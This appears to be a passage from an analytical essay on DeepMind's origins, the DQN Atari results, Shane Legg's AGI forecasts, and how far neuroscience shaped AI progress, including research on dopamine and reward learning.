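They also came from different parts of brain science. Legg's favourite findings were about dopamine and reward. Hassabis studied the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, and was best known for showing that people with amnesia from damage to it also struggle to imagine new scenes. Hodson notes that an Australian team questioned Hassabis's doctoral findings in 2018, and takes this as a sign that the science behind DeepMind was unsettled. This is only a limited objection, because a machine can benefit from a memory system whether or not human imagination depends on the hippocampus.

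Hodson also traces DeepMind's interest in reinforcement learning to Hassabis's love of games and neuroscience. This account leaves out Legg, who had worked on reward-seeking agents since his doctorate and had publicly defended reinforcement learning as a route to AGI. Judging from the documents, Hassabis seems to have brought his own brain-inspired programme, while Legg seems to have brought a theory of general agents, a strong belief in reward learning and many contacts among people who took AGI seriously. No document from the time records how they divided the thinking.

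### A milestone made of games

In his 2011 interview, Legg was asked for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. He called the question difficult, but thought "we'll be getting close" once a machine could learn a "really wide range of games" from a stream of raw perception and transfer what it understood from one game to another.

DeepMind was already heading towards the first two parts. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that games suited a young company because they are self-contained, a program can practise them as often as needed, and the score provides a clear goal. The team began with Pong. Its program received only the pixels on the screen, not the ball's position or speed. For perhaps two months or more (Hassabis wasn't sure), it lost every game 21–0, and he began to wonder whether they were 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point,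 and soon it was winning whole games.

The full results appeared in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), by Volodymyr Mnih and 18 colleagues, including Legg and Hassabis. They called the program a deep Q-network, or DQN. It plays an Atari game and learns from it in a repeating cycle:

1. The program takes the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It needs more than one frame because a still picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
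2. A deep neural network processes these pixels. Its first three layers are convolutional, which means that they slide small pattern detectors across the whole image. The final layer produces one number for each joystick action, an estimate of the total future reward that will follow if the program takes that action now.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Sometimes it picks at random in order to discover new things. It does this all the time at first, and a tenth of the time after a million frames.
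4. It stores what happened in a memory of the last million experiences. Each entry contains the situation, the action, the change in score and the situation that followed.
5. It draws 32 entries from this memory at random and adjusts the network to make its estimates for them more accurate. This is experience replay.

The correction in step 5 is Q-learning. If Q(s, a) is the network's estimate for action a in situation s, the error is

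δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose the network values moving left at 2, the move scores 1 point, and the best action in the next situation has a value of 3. With γ = 0.99, as in the paper, the corrected estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so the error is 1.97. The program then changes the network's weights slightly to shrink that error. This is the dopamine equation from the monkey experiments with action values in place of situation values.

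Training a neural network with Q-learning had often been unstable, and Mnih and colleagues blamed this partly on the order of the data. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in sequence keeps adjusting to whatever is currently on the screen. Drawing past experiences at random breaks up the sequence and lets the program use each experience about eight times instead of once.

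A second cause was that every change to the network also changed the targets it was learning from. To fix this, the team calculated the targets with a frozen copy of the network, which they replaced with an up-to-date copy only every 10,000 updates.

### What the agent could do

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 Atari games, using the same network design and settings for every game. It scored higher than the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them. They also compared it with a professional games tester, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. DQN reached at least 75% on 29 games.

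On some games DQN was far better than the tester. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's gain over random play was therefore about 1,327% of the tester's, or (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7). On the same measure, DQN scored 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points. Random moves almost never reach the first reward, so the program had almost no rewards to learn from.

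The team then removed replay and the frozen copy, separately and together, and trained the program on five games for a shorter time. These are its best average scores:

| Game | Both | No frozen copy | No replay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
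| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Without replay, the Breakout score fell by 97%, but in Seaquest, removing the frozen copy lowered the score more than removing replay did. Depth mattered at least as much as either. When the team replaced the deep network with a linear one and kept everything else, the Breakout score fell to 3.0.

DQN met Legg's milestone only in part. It learned from raw pixels, and 49 games is a fairly wide range, although it played many of them badly. Mnih and colleagues showed that one learning method could master many games, but they did not show transfer between games. They trained a new network from scratch for each game, and each trained network could play only that game. Training used 50 million frames per game, the equivalent of about 38 days of play. The human tester had about two hours of practice per game, but already knew from everyday life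 that ladders are for climbing and skulls signal danger.

The experiment tested one design on 49 games, which makes it a practical version of the measure of intelligence Legg devised with Hutter. The paper's note on contributions lists Legg among those who conceived the problem and the technical framework, but not among those who developed the algorithms. The note doesn't identify which ideas were his.

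### How much came from the brain?

Mnih and colleagues linked several parts of their work to the brain. They cited the parallels between dopamine signals and temporal difference learning as evidence that animals combine reward learning with layered perception. They noted that research on the visual cortex had inspired convolutional networks. They called experience replay "biologically inspired" and suggested that the hippocampus does something similar when it quickly reactivates recent experiences during rest.

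The same parts also have a history in engineering. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. Long-Ji Lin, who worked on learning robots, published experience replay in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton reported that groups of cells in the rat hippocampus that are active together during exploration tend to be active together again during sleep. Theorists had suggested earlier that the hippocampus might teach the cortex during sleep, but a machine learning researcher who wanted to use replay in 2013 could take it from Lin. An earlier version of the DQN work, which covered seven games and appeared that year without Legg or Hassabis among its authors, cited Lin for replay and did not mention the hippocampus.

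Hassabis told the Summit audience in 2010, well before DQN worked, that AI should imitate the brain's replay. This is evidence against the biology being a later gloss, which the difference between the two versions could otherwise suggest. Quite plausibly, evidence from the brain made DeepMind's leaders more confident in a method that engineers already had. That would be the kind of help Legg predicted in his hints argument, although his own list of hints was mostly about reward and the layout of the brain and didn't include replay.

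The choice of Q-learning is a clearer case. By 2009 brain recordings had not settled whether animals use it or an alternative such as Sarsa, but DeepMind didn't need an answer. Mnih and colleagues gave a purely engineering reason for choosing Q-learning. Most of the experiences in the program's memory come from older versions of the network, which would often have acted differently. Sarsa in its standard form learns the value of the player's current behaviour, so old experiences can mislead it, whereas Q-learning can learn from actions the current network wouldn't take.

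DQN was also entirely model-free, so it left out one of the hints Legg valued most, the brain's ability to switch between using stored values and looking ahead. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did look ahead, but it searched with the exact rules of Go instead of learning a model of its world. Hassabis and David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo project, had been discussing a Go program since they were students in the 1990s, before Hassabis took up neuroscience.

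So the research supports a weaker version of the thesis than the one in Hassabis's 2010 interview. Neuroscience encouraged the team to combine reward learning, layered perception and memory, but the working versions of all three came from machine learning, as did the frozen copy of the network and the fast hardware that made training practical.

### The company's own account

DeepMind continued to describe its approach as a combination of fields. Hassabis (2014) attributed its breakthroughs to "deep learning, reinforcement learning and systems neuroscience" in *General Artificial Intelligence*, the notice for a seminar at UCL. The fullest statement was *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review in *Neuron* by Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. Legg was not an author, so the review is evidence of what DeepMind's neuroscientists thought,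 but not direct evidence of what he thought.

Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), three of the review's four authors, introduced it on the company's website in *AI and Neuroscience*. They acknowledged that people attributed recent progress to new statistical methods and faster computers, but argued that people often overlooked the contribution of ideas from neuroscience.

"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" describes two uses of neuroscience in AI research. The first is inspiration, where a finding about the brain suggests a new algorithm. The second is validation, where researchers find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have, which makes that algorithm more likely to belong in a general intelligence. Legg had made a very similar argument about temporal difference learning to a sceptical reader in 2009. The review also treats biological plausibility as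 a guide and not a strict requirement, which avoids some of the problems with copying accidental features of the brain.

The review's examples include attention, working memory and continual learning, which is the ability to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. For continual learning, DeepMind researchers had developed a method that finds the connections in a network that matter most for earlier tasks and makes them harder to change. They based it on evidence that the brain protects some of its connections in a similar way. This is a better example of inspiration than experience replay, because the biological finding came before the method. The review, however, says that theories about the brain's memory systems directly inspired experience replay, and compares DQN's memory to "a very primitive hippocampus". It lists transfer between tasks, the missing part of Legg's milestone, among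 the remaining problems.

Samuel Gershman, a computational neuroscientist at Harvard, disputed this kind of history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He examined claims that discoveries about the brain had driven progress in AI and concluded that AI researchers had taken only loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas had mostly passed from engineering to neuroscience. The dopamine work fits his view well, because neuroscientists borrowed temporal difference learning from machine learning to explain their recordings. Replay also fits reasonably well, given Lin's dates.

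Gershman's criticism weakens the case for inspiration much more than the case for validation. A designer who is unsure whether reward learning can scale up has a reason to persist after learning that brains use it, even if engineers invented it first. DeepMind's founders were in roughly that position when their program was losing at Pong. But validation can only support methods that someone has already found, and in 2009 Legg had said that the field lacked the right algorithms.

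## What Legg has said since, and how his expectations turned out

By 2023, Legg thought researchers had found a large part of what was missing. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said that "something fundamental has changed" and that people now had a scalable way to build models with some understanding of what was going on. He was talking about foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, usually to predict what comes next, and then adapted to many tasks. The models still had gaps, but he saw no big obstacles to filling them.

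### The forecast, retold

Patel asked Legg how he had arrived so early at a forecast that now looked reasonable. Legg said he formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use more of both more valuable, which would give people more reason to look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing power and data more valuable and attract more investment. He expected that in the 2020s people would be able to train models on much more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

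The brain plays no part in this account. That is only weak evidence that Legg changed his mind about neuroscience, because he made the forecast before he became interested in the subject, and his year of reading about the brain hadn't changed his most likely date. The bigger difference is that in 2009 he expected hints from the brain to narrow the search for algorithms, while in the 2023 version strong incentives make it likely that somebody will find a scalable one, wherever they look.

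Legg did not say in this interview, or in the 2025 one discussed below, that neuroscience had mattered less than he expected. Any such change in his view is inferred from what he now emphasises.

Legg's predicted dates for AGI have changed very little. In *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, he gave even odds of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish". In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview by the mathematician Hannah Fry, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can. "Full AGI", which would match even the most exceptional human thinkers, would follow three to six years later. He pointed out that the 2028 forecast was already on his blog in 2009.

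### A predictor first

Legg claims that one of his early ideas anticipated foundation models, but it comes from his doctorate, not his time at the Gatsby Unit. Patel pointed out that Legg's 2008 thesis had proposed text compression as a test of intelligence, and that developers now train language models in much the same way. A model that predicts text better also compresses it better, because an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record a word that the model gave probability p. A word with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and one with probability 1/2 takes one.

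Legg agreed and called what had happened "very aligned" with his thesis. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, adds search and a reward signal to a perfect predictor. Legg concluded that anyone with an extremely good predictor has already solved much of the problem.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and last author Legg, develop this argument in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They suggest that training a huge model to predict internet text can serve as a rough, computationally feasible approximation of AIXI's predictor. Following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning. They concede that this theory is "arguably" not the main driver of modern AI developments. It helps explain why large predictors might be so useful, but engineers mostly discovered that by building them.

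In 2023, Legg thought the missing piece was search. His example was Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The program had rated the move as unlikely but plausible, then found by searching ahead that it was very good. He didn't expect language models to go truly beyond their training data without something similar. Developers have since let models spend extra computing time on reasoning and search, and AI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues, who mention these manuscripts, leave open how much today's models plan explicitly and how much they have learned to plan implicitly.

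Reward learning has also become more important. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have started to match or exceed the original prediction stage in the amount of computing they use. This supports Legg's 2009 hint that reinforcement learning belongs in an AGI, but it doesn't show that anyone needed brain science to work that out.

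### What he still takes from the brain

Legg's most substantial use of neuroscience is to identify what current models lack. He told Patel that a model has two kinds of memory. Its context window, the text it is currently working with, resembles the brain's working memory, and its weights, which change slowly over a long training run, resemble the connections in the cortex. People also have episodic memory, which depends on the hippocampus and lets them remember a name the day after hearing it once. Legg thought models had no equivalent and would probably need a new architecture to gain one.

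He said a designer might want to copy this arrangement because learning one fact quickly and learning general patterns slowly are different optimisation problems, and a system that does both may work better with a separate mechanism for each. That makes the hippocampus more than an accident of biology, though an engineer could see the case for separate mechanisms without knowing any anatomy.

By December 2025 Legg had a rough design. New information might go into a retrieval system, which he called "episodic memory, if you like", and over time be trained back into the underlying model. This is close to the replay during sleep that Hassabis in 2010 had wanted AI to imitate. Legg was describing a possible solution and did not report an experiment.

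He also uses human performance as the standard for AGI. The measure of intelligence he devised with Hutter depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, and he told Patel that this problem remained unsolved. His practical answer was to favour the kinds of environment people live in and compare machines with people. In the 2025 interview he proposed a two-stage test. A machine would first have to match typical human performance on perhaps thousands of tasks. A team with full access to the machine's internals would then spend a month or two looking for any ordinary cognitive task it failed.

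Legg directs the DeepMind Institute with Hassabis and James Manyika. Its launch essay sets a higher bar for AGI, requiring a system to show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Legg also told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. Both standards depend on what people can do, and a tester can apply them without knowing how people's brains do it.

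A third use is a comparison of hardware, which Legg offered Fry as a reason to think human intelligence is not the upper limit.

| | Brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

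In 2009, one of Legg's blog readers took the brain's low power consumption as a reason to doubt that computers were heading in the right direction. Legg now takes it as a sign of how far machines could surpass the brain. The numbers do show that physics allows much bigger and faster thinking machines than a brain, but a designer still has to know how to use the extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every serious domain, including chess.

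His safety proposal draws on psychology instead. In both interviews he said an AI facing a difficult ethical choice should list its options, predict their consequences with a model of the world, and judge them against a set of values before acting. He calls this "system two safety", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, instinctive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Legg dismissed cognitive science in 2009, but he now uses one of its best-known ideas to address a problem that he considers very important and admits he hasn't solved.

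### Is reward learning well understood?

Legg's most confident prediction about neuroscience was that researchers would understand reward learning in the brain fairly well by about 2020. They learned a great deal, but several results complicated his 2009 view of it.

The first concerned the two controllers, one that relies on stored values and one that looks ahead. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman, Seymour and colleagues (2011) scanned 17 people as each made 201 pairs of choices. The first choice in each pair, between A and B, led to one of two further pairs of options. A led to one of these pairs 70% of the time, and B led to the other 70% of the time. Each option in those pairs had a slowly changing chance of paying out money.

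Suppose someone picks A, unexpectedly lands in the second pair and wins. A model-free learner tends to pick A again because a reward followed that choice, while a model-based learner tends to switch to B because B leads to the second pair more reliably.

People seemed to combine the two methods, as Legg had said. Activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of prediction, although the earlier theory had tied the prediction error there to the model-free system. The brain may therefore not separate the two methods as sharply as that theory suggested.

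In the standard theory of prediction errors, dopamine neurons share a single expectation, the average future reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson, Uchida and colleagues, 2020) revised that theory, proposing that different neurons learn different expectations, some optimistic and some pessimistic. The team came from DeepMind and Harvard and included Hassabis but not Legg.

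If a cue leads to 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability, a learner that adjusts equally to good and bad surprises settles on an estimate of 5. One that adjusts three times as strongly to good surprises settles on 7.5, the value of V at which 3 × (10 − V) = V. One with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. Together, the three estimates carry information about the spread of possible rewards that the average alone does not.

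The team tested this on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The neurons switched from a dip to a burst at different amounts, whereas they should all have switched at about the same amount if they shared one expectation. The more optimistic neurons also tended to respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts. DeepMind researchers had already developed this kind of learning for AI in 2017, so the idea went from engineering to neuroscience, as temporal difference learning had.

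Jeong and colleagues (2022) posed a more basic challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, arguing that dopamine doesn't signal a reward prediction error at all. On their theory, an animal that gets a reward looks back for whatever reliably came before it, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times without any cue. A prediction error should start large and then stay level or shrink as the mice get used to the rewards, but the dopamine response grew.

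Defenders of temporal difference learning have a good reply to part of this. Qian, Burrell, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that a smell predicted water and then added extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the smell and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second smell came before the extra water, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. Jeong's model did not explain this pattern, but temporal difference learning did, provided the model represented the time between trials in a suitable way.

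That condition matters because a theorist who can freely choose how to divide experience into situations can fit many results. Qian and colleagues partly answered this worry by training neural networks that developed suitable representations by themselves. Jeong's laboratory has since reported another awkward finding, that mice need only about a tenth as many pairings of a cue and a reward when the rewards come ten times further apart. A learner that adjusts by a fixed fraction each time wouldn't show this effect.

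The experts who told Legg in 2009 that they would understand reward learning within ten years were therefore too optimistic. Temporal difference learning remains a very strong theory of dopamine, but researchers still disagree about whether it is right. Legg had also expected the choice between actor-critic, Q-learning and Sarsa to become clearer within about a year, but none of these studies settled it.

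### Cortex, computing and new AGI groups

Legg's predictions about the cortex were more accurate. He had expected neuroscientists to help little with it and machine learning to produce a substitute within ten years, a layered model that could predict how its input would unfold. This description fits foundation models fairly well. Most of them use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. In 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion adjustable weights, that a model trained to predict text could perform many new tasks given a few examples.

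The transformer was not among the four lines of work Legg had named, although he had allowed for "similar methods". It came from work on translation, not from studies of the cortex, though artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons. The substitute was still incomplete in December 2025, when Legg told Fry that models struggled to judge which of two cars was bigger if one was further away. He expected developers to fix some such problems with more data of the right kind and others with new algorithms.

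His pessimism about cortical theory has held up too. *Creating Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for a brain-based route to AGI, describes neuroscience as "data-rich but theory-poor" and says that people know very little about the brain at a computational level. It calls for AI researchers to use more neuroscience, so there is no obvious reason for it to play down the field's achievements.

Legg was also right that more groups would start AGI projects from 2015 and that these projects would become mainstream and well funded. OpenAI began in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. But he had expected this to happen partly because of a better understanding of the brain's architecture, along with faster computers and better machine learning, and there is much less evidence that brain science played a part. In 2023 he told Patel that ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, had been very influential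 in attracting investment, and that AlphaGo had changed some people's minds.

Genewein and colleagues also give growth figures that leave little for neuroscience to explain. They estimate that computing power per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. They attribute the gains in algorithms largely to many small improvements. Legg's hardware forecast was only slightly early. He had expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and Frontier, an American machine, passed that mark in 2022.

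### Whether AI still needs the brain

*Creating Intelligence* argues that building more biologically plausible AI is a practical way past the limits of deep learning, because evolution has already solved two problems that AI still has. The brain uses little power and keeps learning throughout life, while AI systems use megawatts and have trouble with continual learning. *Creating Intelligence* proposes inferring the brain's core algorithms from how groups of neurons represent information.

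This is Legg's 2009 argument in a new setting. But people can copy the brain's solutions only if they understand them, and *Creating Intelligence* itself says that they mostly don't. The argument is stronger for memory than for energy use, because researchers have a fairly specific account of how a fast memory and a slow one might cooperate, and Legg could sketch a system based on it in a few sentences.

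Anyone arguing that scale has made brain science unnecessary can cite Genewein and colleagues, who write that "the recent success of AI is due to scaling", meaning larger models, more data and more computing power. They also say that scaling won't be enough for human-level AGI. Their list of what is missing resembles Legg's and includes continual learning and better working memory, but most of the remedies they discuss come from engineering, such as retrieving stored text or using network designs that handle longer inputs. They mention hardware with brain-like "spiking" neurons only as one of several speculative changes that might save energy or data.

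Scaling has the better record so far, since it produced the foundation models that Legg credits with changing the field. But that record comes mostly from learning on huge fixed datasets, and continual learning is a different problem. For continual learning, Genewein and colleagues cite, among other methods, DeepMind's brain-inspired 2017 technique for protecting important connections.
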